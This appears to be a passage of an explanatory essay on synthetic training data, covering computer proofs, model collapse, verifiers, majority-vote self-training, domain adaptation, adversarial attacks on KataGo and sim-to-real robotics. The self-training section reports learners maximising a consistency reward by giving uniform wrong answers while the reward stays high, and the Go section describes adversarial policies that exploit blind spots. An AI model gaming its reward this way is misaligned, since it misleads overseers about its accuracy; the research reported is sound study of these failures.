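Tyler Burge gave a different account in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He argued that people can know a theorem a priori, meaning that their justification doesn't come from sense experience, even if they learned it from a computer. They have to see the printout, but only to find out which theorem it contains. Similarly, a student has to hear a teacher's words to follow a proof, but the sound of the words isn't part of why the theorem is true. In Burge's view, people are entitled to accept what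 is presented to them as true if they understand it and have no reason to doubt it. This entitlement doesn't rest on experience, and it can extend to computers.

The Collatz episode raises a problem for the condition about doubt. Once people knew about the bug, they had a reason to distrust Lean proofs, and empirical information about software versions and repairs reassured them. Burge could reply that this information only removes a reason for doubt and doesn't justify belief in a theorem. That reply seems less convincing for software than for a teacher's testimony, because people choose proof checkers largely by their track record.

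But Tymoczko's argument may prove too much. A long handwritten proof also depends on memory, legible notes and attentive referees, all of which can fail. If dependence on a fallible physical process made a theorem empirical, nearly all mathematics would be empirical.

What justifies a result is different from how someone learns it. The rules of arithmetic settle that 17 × 23 = 391. If a faulty chip prints 392, repeating the calculation on another machine or on paper can reveal the mistake, and measuring anything else wouldn't help. But only measurements can show whether real cars stop after 29 m, as the braking formula predicts. De Moura makes a similar distinction in calling the Lean bug an implementation error and not a hole in the underlying theory. Tymoczko is right that our confidence in a computer proof depends partly on experience, but this doesn't make the theorem a claim about the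 world.

### Reasoning or imitation?

Some people in online discussions of AI training object to calling material such as model-written proofs "synthetic data", because the phrase suggests to them fake records that imitate the distribution of real ones. If a model proves a new lemma and the next model trains on the proof, they see no fundamental difference between that proof and a human mathematician's work. They would rather call the proof reasoning, because it is the condensed result of a long search.

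This describes AlphaProof's training data well. A proof can be valid without resembling a human proof, whereas an imitation is judged by how closely it resembles the original. Reasoning can still be wrong, though. The reasoning in the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew contained a sign error.

Someone also has to choose what to reason about. One participant in such a discussion suggested that finding enough sensible formal statements to prove would be the main difficulty. AlphaProof's development supports this, since translating problems into formal statements took about 100,000 days on one of Google's AI chips, while learning to prove them took about 80,000.

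## What happens when models make and check their own training data?

Proof checkers and the rules of chess almost never produce a wrong result. Most of what developers generate, such as summaries, photographs and advice, can't be checked that reliably. Developers can train on it unchecked, use a verifier that makes mistakes, or check answers from the model being trained by comparing them with each other.

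### Collapse without a check

Suppose cars braking from 20 m/s on dry roads stop after 29 m on average, with a standard deviation of 2 m. An engineer measures 100 stops and fits a bell curve to them by calculating their mean and variance (the average squared difference from the mean). The engineer then uses the curve to generate 100 artificial stops, fits a second curve to those alone, and uses the second curve to generate the data for a third.

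On average, the curves get narrower. For *n* stops with true variance σ², the squared distances from the true mean add up to *n*σ² on average. But the engineer doesn't know the true mean and has to use the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample. This lowers the sum by *n* times the squared error of the sample mean. That squared error averages σ²/*n*, so the sum drops by σ² to (*n* − 1)σ². The maximum-likelihood estimate, which makes the observed stops as probable as possible, divides the sum by *n*. So

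expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance.

With *n* = 100, each round loses on average 1% of the remaining variance, so after 100 rounds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, is left. This is an average over many repetitions of the whole experiment, and a few repetitions that end with a large variance raise it. The median repetition keeps only about 13%.

The mean also shifts in every round, by a random amount whose variance is the current variance divided by *n*. Over 100 rounds, the expected squared drift is 63% of the original variance, exactly as much variance as the curve has lost. If many engineers ran the experiment, each would end up with a narrow curve, but the curves would be centered at different distances.

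Statisticians usually correct the estimate by dividing by *n* − 1, which keeps the average variance constant, but the curves still collapse. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and the product of such factors shrinks in the long run. For example, 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, and their product is 0.75. In almost every repetition, the variance shrinks towards zero, while in a few it grows very large.

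*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved this for the corrected estimate. The variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original distribution grows without limit. The paper distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and often varies much less.

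They also described what happens to separate kinds of case. If 1% of stops are on ice and each round draws 100 stops, there is a 37% chance that a round contains no icy stop at all. Icy stops can't return after that, because the next generator has never seen one. In the end only one kind of case is left, and the chance that a given kind survives equals its original share. Ice would disappear in 99% of repetitions. (Biologists know the same process as genetic drift.)

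To test language models, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a continuation for every block of 64 tokens, and the next model was trained on these continuations. The first model reached a perplexity of 34 on real articles, which means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally probable tokens. Later models were 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round, the models got only slightly worse.

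The paper appeared in *Nature* and made model collapse widely known, but its experiment was small and probably exaggerated the effect by generating text with beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuations, so its output is less varied than the training data even if the model has learned that data perfectly.

### Keeping the earlier data

In the main version of that experiment, each round's data replaced all the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this is unrealistic, because people don't delete the internet's old text when models add new text. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote as many new stories as the original collection contained. The loss on held-out stories rose from round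 to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the researchers kept the old stories and added the new ones.

The accumulated collection was also larger, which could have explained the difference. So the researchers had the latest model write a collection of the same size, without any older stories. The loss still rose, though more slowly. The "real" stories in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data helps even if people didn't write it.

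The mathematics is simplest for an average. Let *m*ₖ be the estimated mean after *k* rounds, and *e*ₖ the sampling error of the batch that round *k* adds. The first batch is real, so *m*₁ = μ + *e*₁, where μ is the true mean. In round *k*, the older *k* − 1 batches have an average of *m*ₖ₋₁. The new batch comes from a generator with that same mean, so its average is *m*ₖ₋₁ + *e*ₖ. Averaging all *k* batches gives

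*m*ₖ = *m*ₖ₋₁ + *e*ₖ/*k*.

The error from round *k* counts only 1/*k* as much as it would if the new batch had replaced the others. If all the batches are equally noisy, the expected squared error is the first estimate's multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear regression, building on earlier work on replacement. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

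| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest batch | 10 | 100 | Grows without limit |
| Only the latest generator's output, but a larger batch each round | 2.9 | 5.2 | Grows without limit, slowly |
| All batches, real and synthetic | 1.55 | 1.63 | At most 1.64 |

After 100 rounds, only 1% of the accumulated data are real, and the error is still bounded. But no later model in this theory is as good as the first one, which trained on real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) criticizes accumulation for the same reason, citing work in which the final model did worse than one trained only on real data.

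Increasing the batch size fast enough can also prevent collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much data this requires. In the braking example, doubling the number of artificial stops every round would limit the total expected loss of variance to about 2%, but the twentieth doubling would require more than 100 million stops.

The bound also doesn't hold for every kind of model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on 200,000 photographs of faces. Even with accumulated data, the error kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear.

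### What counts as collapse

In the table, accumulation increases the squared error by up to 64%, and then the error stops growing. Whether this is collapse depends on the definition. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern the error on real data: it rises catastrophically, rises at all, or rises without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: its variance vanishes, its rare cases disappear, distinct groups of cases merge or get lost, or cases appear that the original never contained. Under the eighth, collapse means that additional data improve the model less than they should.

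Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because of this. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

A single result can also meet two of the definitions for different reasons. In the theorem about bell curves, the variance vanishes and the expected error grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the error grows entirely because the mean wanders, though the vanishing variance may seem to be the cause.

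Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic scenarios depend on deleting all earlier data, which developers don't do, but that losing rare cases is a real danger. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this is one side's account of the dispute, but the point about definitions is easy to verify. The argument about realistic conditions is weaker, because old data don't cover later events even when they stay available, and the theory of accumulation assumes that the true distribution never changes. So Shumailov and colleagues' advice to value new records of what people do still makes sense.

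Researchers hadn't agreed on a definition of model collapse by the end of 2025, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes. Recent work focuses more on when collapse happens than on whether it is inevitable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that train on each other's output. In its theory, a model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source of information. A model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model generating that data depends only on stable sources.

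Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on accumulated synthetic data and estimated its ability in separate school mathematics skills. It got better at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, and worse at weak ones such as algebra and scheduling, a pattern that an average score can hide. To counter this, they identified the skills a model lacked, had it write questions about those skills, and kept the questions on which its plausible answers moderately disagreed. One model's average on four reasoning tests rose from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% after training on human data.

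The mathematical results on both sides are compatible. Repeatedly replacing the original data with model output destroys information, and keeping the original data limits the damage. It is still unclear how much large models lose on rare cases and weak skills, and averages don't measure this. Luo and colleagues had a strong outside model check all the answers, so correct answers alone didn't prevent the problem.

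### How good does a verifier have to be?

Accumulation limits the damage, but it doesn't explain how a model trained on generated data could outperform its generator. A verifier can make this possible by selecting good answers that the generator sometimes produces but can't identify itself. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a transformer trained on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. (Eigenvalues describe how strongly a matrix stretches space in certain directions.) For each new matrix, the researchers took either the model's default answer or a list of 50 candidates, and counted an answer as correct if its relative error was below a set tolerance.

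| Answer used | Correct within 2% | Correct within 1% | Correct within 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's default answer | 66.9% | 20.2% | 2.4% |
| The best of 50 candidates, according to an exact check | 90.4% | 60.4% | 22.9% |
| The candidate that the generator considered most probable | 65.9% | 19.2% | 2.4% |

The list often included good answers, but the generator's probabilities didn't help to find them. Checking the answers also mattered in training. A new transformer trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the generator, even though it had 50 times as many examples. In a version described on Feng and colleagues' conference poster, the generator produced 12 million answers, and the exact check kept the roughly 20% that were within 1% of the truth. A new transformer trained on those was correct within 2% on 95% of matrices, up from 67%.

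The exact check compared each answer with the true eigenvalues, which a standard program can calculate. Since that program could supply perfect labels, nobody would need generated answers for this task. The experiment is still useful because the researchers could deliberately make the verifier less accurate and see how much error was tolerable.

For that they had a theory, in which every example has one of two labels. The generator gives the wrong label with probability *p*. The verifier accepts a share φ of the right labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Right labels that pass then make up (1 − *p*)φ of all examples, and wrong labels that pass make up *p*ψ. The right ones are in the majority if (1 − *p*)φ > *p*ψ, which is the same as

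*p* < *p*\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and colleagues call *p*\* the breakdown point. A verifier that accepts 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 1/(1 + 0.3/0.9) = 0.75. If 700 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the verifier accepts 270 right and 210 wrong labels, and the learner can still find the right rule. If 800 are wrong, it accepts 180 right and 240 wrong labels. Without a verifier, φ and ψ are both 1, so the breakdown point is 0.5.

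According to the theorem, a learner with unlimited data is as accurate as the best possible classifier below the breakdown point and always wrong above it, because with two labels it learns the exact opposite of the truth. This sharp switch depends on the strong assumptions that the learner is a linear classifier, the classes are symmetric, and the verifier accepts or rejects each example independently of the others.

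Real mistakes also tend to cluster. Suppose a generator labels 95% of road situations correctly but labels every icy one "safe", and the verifier accepts those labels. The overall error rate is far below any breakdown point, but a flexible learner will get every icy road wrong. The formula would have to hold separately for each kind of case the learner can tell apart.

The eigenvalue experiment fits the theory only loosely. When verifiers let through a random share of the wrong answers, the new transformer began to beat the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the generator's error rate, but that rate was about 0.8 at the 1% tolerance. One likely reason is that eigenvalues can be wrong in many ways. Wrong answers that disagree with each other don't teach the transformer a single wrong rule, so it can still learn the right one when they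 outnumber the correct answers.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better verifier, either. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues had a fine-tuned Llama 2 model summarise news articles, then selected summaries for the next round of training. Choosing summaries with a stronger Llama 3 model worked no better than choosing them at random, but letting the generator choose led to an improvement. They suggest that the generator picked summaries that were easy to learn from, and that articles it hadn't trained on added new information. The best method was to keep the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Training on the top 12.5% by this measure beat training on the full set of human summaries, although the test score was also based on shared words.

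### Learning what the verifier believes

Over many rounds, a verifier's systematic mistakes matter more than its random ones. Suppose a learner estimates the average braking distance at 26 m when it is really 29 m. It generates distances around 26 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. The verifier, an engineer who believes the average is 31 m, accepts only distances from 27 to 35 m. The engineer rejects most of the distances because they are below 27 m. The rest average 28.3 m, which becomes the learner's new estimate.

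With plenty of data in every round, the next three estimates are 29.2, 29.7 and 30.0 m. The estimate comes close to the true value in the second round and then moves away from it. It stops changing only at 31 m, where the engineer rejects equally many distances on both sides, so the average stays the same.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear regression. The verifier accepts an example if it is close enough to the prediction of a set of parameters θ꜀, called the verifier's "knowledge center". Each round of filtering and retraining shrinks the learner's expected distance from θ꜀ by a constant factor, apart from sampling noise, which fades if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Without a verifier, retraining doesn't move the learner in any consistent direction, so more data can limit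 its random drift but can't make the learner better.

The early rounds can help even if the verifier is biased. A learner trained on a few real examples has a large random error, and it improves as long as filtering reduces that error by more than the bias the verifier introduces. In later rounds there is little random error left to remove, so the bias outweighs the gain. Only an unbiased verifier leads to lasting improvement, which agrees with the earlier result that a training loop can gain no more information than its outside signal supplies.

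Yi and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images and a second network, the verifier, to distinguish real digits from generated ones. In each round, the generator trained on the 10% of its images of each digit that the verifier scored as most realistic. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the digits degraded badly.

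This is a large improvement, but the best verifier had trained on the 60,000 real images. Its verdicts passed information from all of them to the generator, which still ended up slightly worse than one trained on the images directly. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. The experiment therefore supports the theory but doesn't show that filtering reduces the amount of real data needed. It would do so if a good verifier already existed for another reason, or if people could judge images more cheaply than they could collect them.

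The theory also assumes one correct set of parameters, but Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single "true model" for a learner to approach. The verifier in the digit experiment also rejected hard-to-draw varieties of a digit more often than easy ones, a bias that a single distance can't represent.

### Why stricter checking can raise the error

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows that even a verifier with access to the truth can be too strict. In the paper's model, a learner first estimates the parameters of a linear formula from real data. It then generates answers to new questions, with some random noise added, and a perfect verifier accepts those within a distance δ of the truth. A smaller δ makes the accepted answers more accurate, but it also changes how many answers are accepted and which ones.

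Once the check is strict, the number of accepted answers falls roughly in proportion to δ. Having fewer answers isn't always harmful, because stricter checking also reduces the part of the learner's error that comes from noise. The squared error of an accepted answer is at most δ², and the learner averages over a number of answers proportional to δ, so this part of its error behaves like δ²/δ = δ.

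The calculation changes if developers update only some of the parameters, as they often do with large models to save computation. The frozen parameters keep their old errors, and these disturb the training of the others however accurate the accepted answers are. If *c* stands for the size of this disturbance, the error behaves like

(δ² + *c*)/δ = δ + *c*/δ.

The sum is smallest at δ = √*c* and rises again if the check gets stricter. Sheen and Zhou found this U-shaped curve in simulations with 20 parameters, 10 of them frozen, when the added noise was large compared with the learner's original error.

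The added noise affects which answers pass the verifier. For example, a learner might predict braking distances well on dry roads but badly on ice. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, a strict verifier accepts its dry-road answers and rejects all its answers about ice, so the learner trains only on questions it already answered well. With some noise, a few answers about ice happen to be accurate enough to pass, and training on them improves its predictions for ice. With too much noise, hardly any answers pass. An intermediate amount worked best in the simulations.

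Sheen and Zhou also used real data, in which people had rated the similarity of pairs of sentences from 0 to 5. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is playing a ..." score about 1.7. They fitted a linear formula with 762 inputs to 2,048 rated pairs, then used it to generate 32,000 noisy ratings for other pairs. The verifier accepted a rating if it differed from the human one by less than a set threshold. They tried 11 thresholds between 0.04 and 3.8 points, and one in the middle led to the lowest error, whether they updated all the parameters or half of them.

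The simple calculation doesn't fully explain the U shape in the fully updated case. The human ratings are also noisy and may contribute to it. The number of accepted ratings seems to have mattered a good deal. When Sheen and Zhou generated enough ratings to get 3,048 accepted ones in every setting, a strict threshold with moderate noise did best.

In Yi and colleagues' theory, by contrast, stricter checking only makes the learner approach the verifier's beliefs faster. The two results don't conflict, because Yi and colleagues assume that every round ends with a fixed number of accepted examples for each direction in which the inputs can vary. This rules out both of the effects that Sheen and Zhou describe. Developers can try to meet this condition by generating more answers to the questions where few pass.

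### Agreement as the check

Without a verifier, developers can use majority voting, because a learner's answers often agree when they are right. The learner answers the same question many times, and developers treat the most common answer as correct. Reinforcement learning then makes the learner more likely to give that answer.

Training a model on its own most common answer can help even if the model is usually wrong. A model might answer 17 × 23 correctly in only 30 of 100 attempts. If its other 70 answers are scattered over dozens of numbers, the most common answer is still 391, and training makes it more frequent. But if the model often forgets a carry and answers 371 in 40 attempts, 371 is the most common answer, and training makes the mistake more frequent.

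The reward also has a more basic flaw, which is that a learner earns the most, on average, by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. Answering "0" to every question would earn the full reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues used this reward to train learners on mathematics problems. At first, these learners improved about as much as learners trained with the correct answers. With longer training, they increasingly produced consistent wrong answers, and their accuracy collapsed. The reward stayed high, so only a test with known answers could reveal the problem.

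Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compare answers to different questions instead. Their method labels a whole set of claims, for example as true or false, and looks for labels that support each other. It scores a labelled set *D* by

*U*(*D*) = α · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

To calculate *P*, a pretrained language model predicts each label from all the others. *P* is the sum of the log probabilities it assigns to the labels, so *P* is high if each label is easy to guess from the rest. *I* counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labelled "true". Without *I*, the method could get a high score by labelling everything "true". The constant α sets the balance between *P* and *I*.

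Nobody can try every combination of labels, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model considers most probable in view of the others.
3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score has risen. Otherwise it usually undoes the change, and does so more and more often as the search goes on.

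The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels. This worked as well as training on the correct labels on two tests, one of judging whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct and one about common misconceptions. It worked better than training on crowd workers' labels for judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues found the results "too good to be true", so they removed the correct labels from their files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and another model.

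The method also did better than people at a task people do poorly, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. It was right 80% of the time, as often as a model trained on the correct labels, while human annotators were right 60% of the time.

In the largest test, the method labelled 5,000 pairs of replies. The researchers used these to train a reward model and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It was better at conversation and safety but worse at mathematics and coding, where developers can often check answers exactly and have the least need to rely on agreement.

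These gains depend on pretraining as well as agreement. Pretraining exposed the model to an enormous amount of human text, much of it about what is true or helpful. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops this into a theory. Many rules can fit a small set of labels, and a preference for coherence favours those that the pretrained model can describe simply. The search for labels uses no supervision, but the paper calls the whole pipeline, including the pretraining, "semi-supervised". The results with different models fit this account. On the misconceptions test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did about as well with its own labels as with the correct ones, while one with 8 billion parameters did somewhat worse.

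Wen and colleagues also tested a case where the theory suggests the method should fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. Labels that follow the sun rule would be perfectly consistent, but so would labels based on rhythm or originality, and nothing in the model's training favored the sun rule.

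## How can data that are true within a model fail in the world?

Labels can be consistent with one another and still not be the ones the developers wanted, as with the poems about the sun. Whole datasets can have the same problem, as the dry-road records did for the driver in Lapland. The data may lack cases the learner will meet or contain them in the wrong proportions, or the source model may give wrong answers about them. A theorem about domain adaptation, the study of learners trained on one distribution and used on another, combines all these problems in one formula.

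### A limit on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered learners that sort cases into two classes. Their example was a spam filter that learns from many people's email and then has to work for a new user, whose email is different. They proved that

target error ≤ training error + *D* + λ.

The target error is the share of cases in the target distribution that the learner gets wrong. The training error is the same share for the distribution that the training data come from. (The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty of finite samples.)

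*D* measures how much the two distributions differ in ways that could matter to the learner. Any two rules that the learner could end up with disagree at some rate in each distribution, and *D* is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of rules. If 20% of the Lapland driver's stops are on ice and the training data contain only dry roads, two rules that agree on dry roads and always disagree on ice would never disagree in training but would disagree in 20% of real stops. *D* is therefore at least 0.2.

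λ depends on the best single rule for both distributions. It is that rule's error on the training distribution plus its error on the target distribution. If no rule does well on both, λ is large, and a learner that does well in training has to do badly in use.

When the learner is wrong on a target case, either the best joint rule is also wrong or the two disagree. So the learner's target error is at most the joint rule's target error plus the frequency of disagreement. This frequency is at most *D* higher than in the training distribution. The two can disagree on a training case only if at least one of them is wrong, so the frequency of disagreement in the training distribution is at most the sum of their training errors. Adding these bounds proves the formula.

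Failures caused by wrong proportions are the easiest to calculate. Suppose a learner gets 1% of common cases wrong and 40% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 5% of the training distribution, its training error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%. If they make up 20% of the cases in use, its target error is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%. The learner makes about three times as many mistakes in use, even though every training label was right. With *D* = 15% and λ = 0, the theorem allows a target error of up to 17.95%. This limit is higher than 8.8% because it also covers a learner that gets all the additional rare cases wrong and all the common cases they replace right.

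Missing cases are worse, because the training error contains no information about them. If the generator never produces the rare cases, developers measure an error of 1%, and *D* rises to 20%. The limit is now 21%, and a learner that gets every rare case wrong nearly reaches it, with an error of 20.8%. Developers who know that rare cases are four times as common in use can correct for wrong proportions by giving those examples more weight, but they can't do this if the data contain no rare cases.

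A wrong source model increases λ instead. Suppose a system must predict whether a car travelling at 20 m/s will stop within 50 m. Icy roads make up 20% of its training data, as they do in the real world, but the simulator gives them the friction of dry roads. It therefore labels every icy road "yes", although a real car would need about 204 m to stop. The situations match the target distribution, so *D* is zero. But on every icy road, any rule must be wrong about either the simulator's label or the real outcome, so λ is at least 20%. A learner that reproduces the simulator perfectly has no training error but is wrong about 20% of real stops.

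### Go programs that lost to a bad player

In Go, as in chess, the source model can't be wrong. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played all its training games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions, and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it could also query KataGo's network to predict the replies. An early adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game. After the researchers blocked this tactic and repeated the training, the new adversary won by getting KataGo to build a large group of stones in the shape of a loop,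 then surrounding the loop and capturing it.

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary. With 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and it sometimes detected the danger only one move before the capture. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

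KataGo's developer, David Wu, wrote in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on these attacks, that loops are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn how to fight around them, and what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough. In an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he described a pattern that may be partly responsible. A group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes. An ordinary one-point eye is usually false (the opponent can eventually destroy it) if the opponent controls at least two of the four diagonal points. This rule can fail for a group that loops back on itself. Similarly, a wrong formula fitted the dry-road records as well as the correct one did, and its error showed only when somebody drove on ice.

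### Attempts to repair KataGo

Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from handmade positions with loops. This soon stopped the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested newer versions of KataGo against adversaries trained against them. They also tried two other defences. In one, a version of KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a Go program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which works mainly by combining neighbouring points on the board. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

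| Go program | Search steps per move | Games won by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some training on loops | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more training on loops | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more training on loops | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

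The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the programs used different amounts of search. But in each case the defended program lost to a variant of the same trick. The nine-round program beat all the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much compute as the program, won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps. It won only 4% when the program used 4,096 steps, so the defence did make attacks harder.

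Tseng and colleagues also found a failure unrelated to loops. Go's superko rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The rule has several versions, but the difference between them almost never matters. Another adversary steered the December 2023 version of KataGo into positions where the rule prevented it from recapturing, and won 91% of games at 512 steps. David Wu commented that changing the version of the rule doesn't change the network's predictions in these positions.

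Because the transformer program was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never explore some kinds of position. This is probably part of the explanation, but human games seem to have a similar gap. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games by strong human players. On positions from 24 of the adversary's games, the conventional network had what they call an attack probability of 70%, compared with 24% for a network that alternated between convolutional and transformer layers. So the network's design matters too, although 24 games are a small sample and nobody had trained a new adversary against the improved network.

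In the interview with Go Magic, David Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, thanks to examples added by hand, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Loops differ in size, the eyes they contain and the groups they are fighting. No set of examples covers every combination, although people usually understand the idea after seeing a few.

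### Robots and the weight of a bin

For robots, the source model can be wrong as well. A physics simulator needs a number for the mass of every object and the friction of every surface, and its makers often have to guess. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares how well several control programs do the same tasks in simulation and on a real robot arm. Every program succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 matched trials, the simulated robot succeeded and the real one failed, while the reverse happened in 10. One program put an object into a bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones. The programs did poorly with the real bin mainly because it was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily pushed it out of place.

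*SO-101 Bench* recommends treating success rates in simulation as an upper limit on real performance, but simulated rates can also be too low. When *DREAM* (2026) tested control programs in a simulated reconstruction of a real workspace, their success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points lower than on the real robot. Both simulators were better at comparing programs than at predicting how often each would succeed. In *DREAM*, three types of program ranked in the same order in simulation as in the real tests on both tasks.

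Those experiments used simulation for testing, whereas *KnowDemo* (2026) used it to generate training data. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained control model for each task, using only demonstrations that they had generated in simulation from videos of people. On the real robot, the model succeeded in 50% to 70% of 20 trials per task. With so few trials, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 81%. The robot failed when something hid the target object from view. It also failed because of missing data, when a microwave or a set of drawers stood far from the positions in the generated demonstrations.

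Adding real demonstrations helps, and a result from Ben-David and colleagues suggests why. If developers give real examples a weight *w* and synthetic ones a weight of 1 − *w* when calculating a learner's error, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − *w*)(*D* + λ). More weight on the real examples therefore reduces the harm from a faulty simulator. But if there are only a few real examples, a large *w* makes the learner depend too much on the quirks of those few, so an intermediate weight is often best. The proof covers sorting into two classes, so it applies only loosely to robots choosing movements.

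Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tested mixtures of this kind on a robot arm in a kitchen and a humanoid robot at a table, with three tasks each. People recorded 50 real demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid. The simulated data were far more plentiful, with 72,000 demonstrations in one kitchen dataset. A program made most of these by cutting human demonstrations into segments, adapting the segments to new object positions and rejoining them. Adding simulated data to the real demonstrations improved the real robots' performance by an average of 38%, even though the simulations differed visibly from the real scenes. The share of simulated examples in the mixture strongly affected performance.

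*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) studied a single task, pushing an object across a surface, in more than 800 real trials. Performance rose with the amount of simulated data and then levelled off, and additional real data raised the plateau. We would expect this from the formula, because more simulated examples reduce the learner's chance errors but don't change *D* or λ.

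In the same experiments, errors in the physics seemed to do more harm than unrealistic images. Some visual difference between simulation and reality even helped, and the best control programs had learned to tell the two apart. This is probably because a program that recognises a simulated image can apply the simulator's physics to it and real physics to the real robot. One rule can then be right in both settings, which makes λ smaller, although the visible difference makes *D* larger. So an easily detected difference isn't always worth removing.

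### Simulated users

A simulator can also imitate people. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe about a month of work at Stanford on HumanLM, a model meant to respond as real users would. They trained one learner on 10,000 responses written by a language model and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and amount of computation. The reward measured how similar in meaning a learner's response was to the one in the dataset. It rose steadily on the synthetic data and barely changed on the real data.

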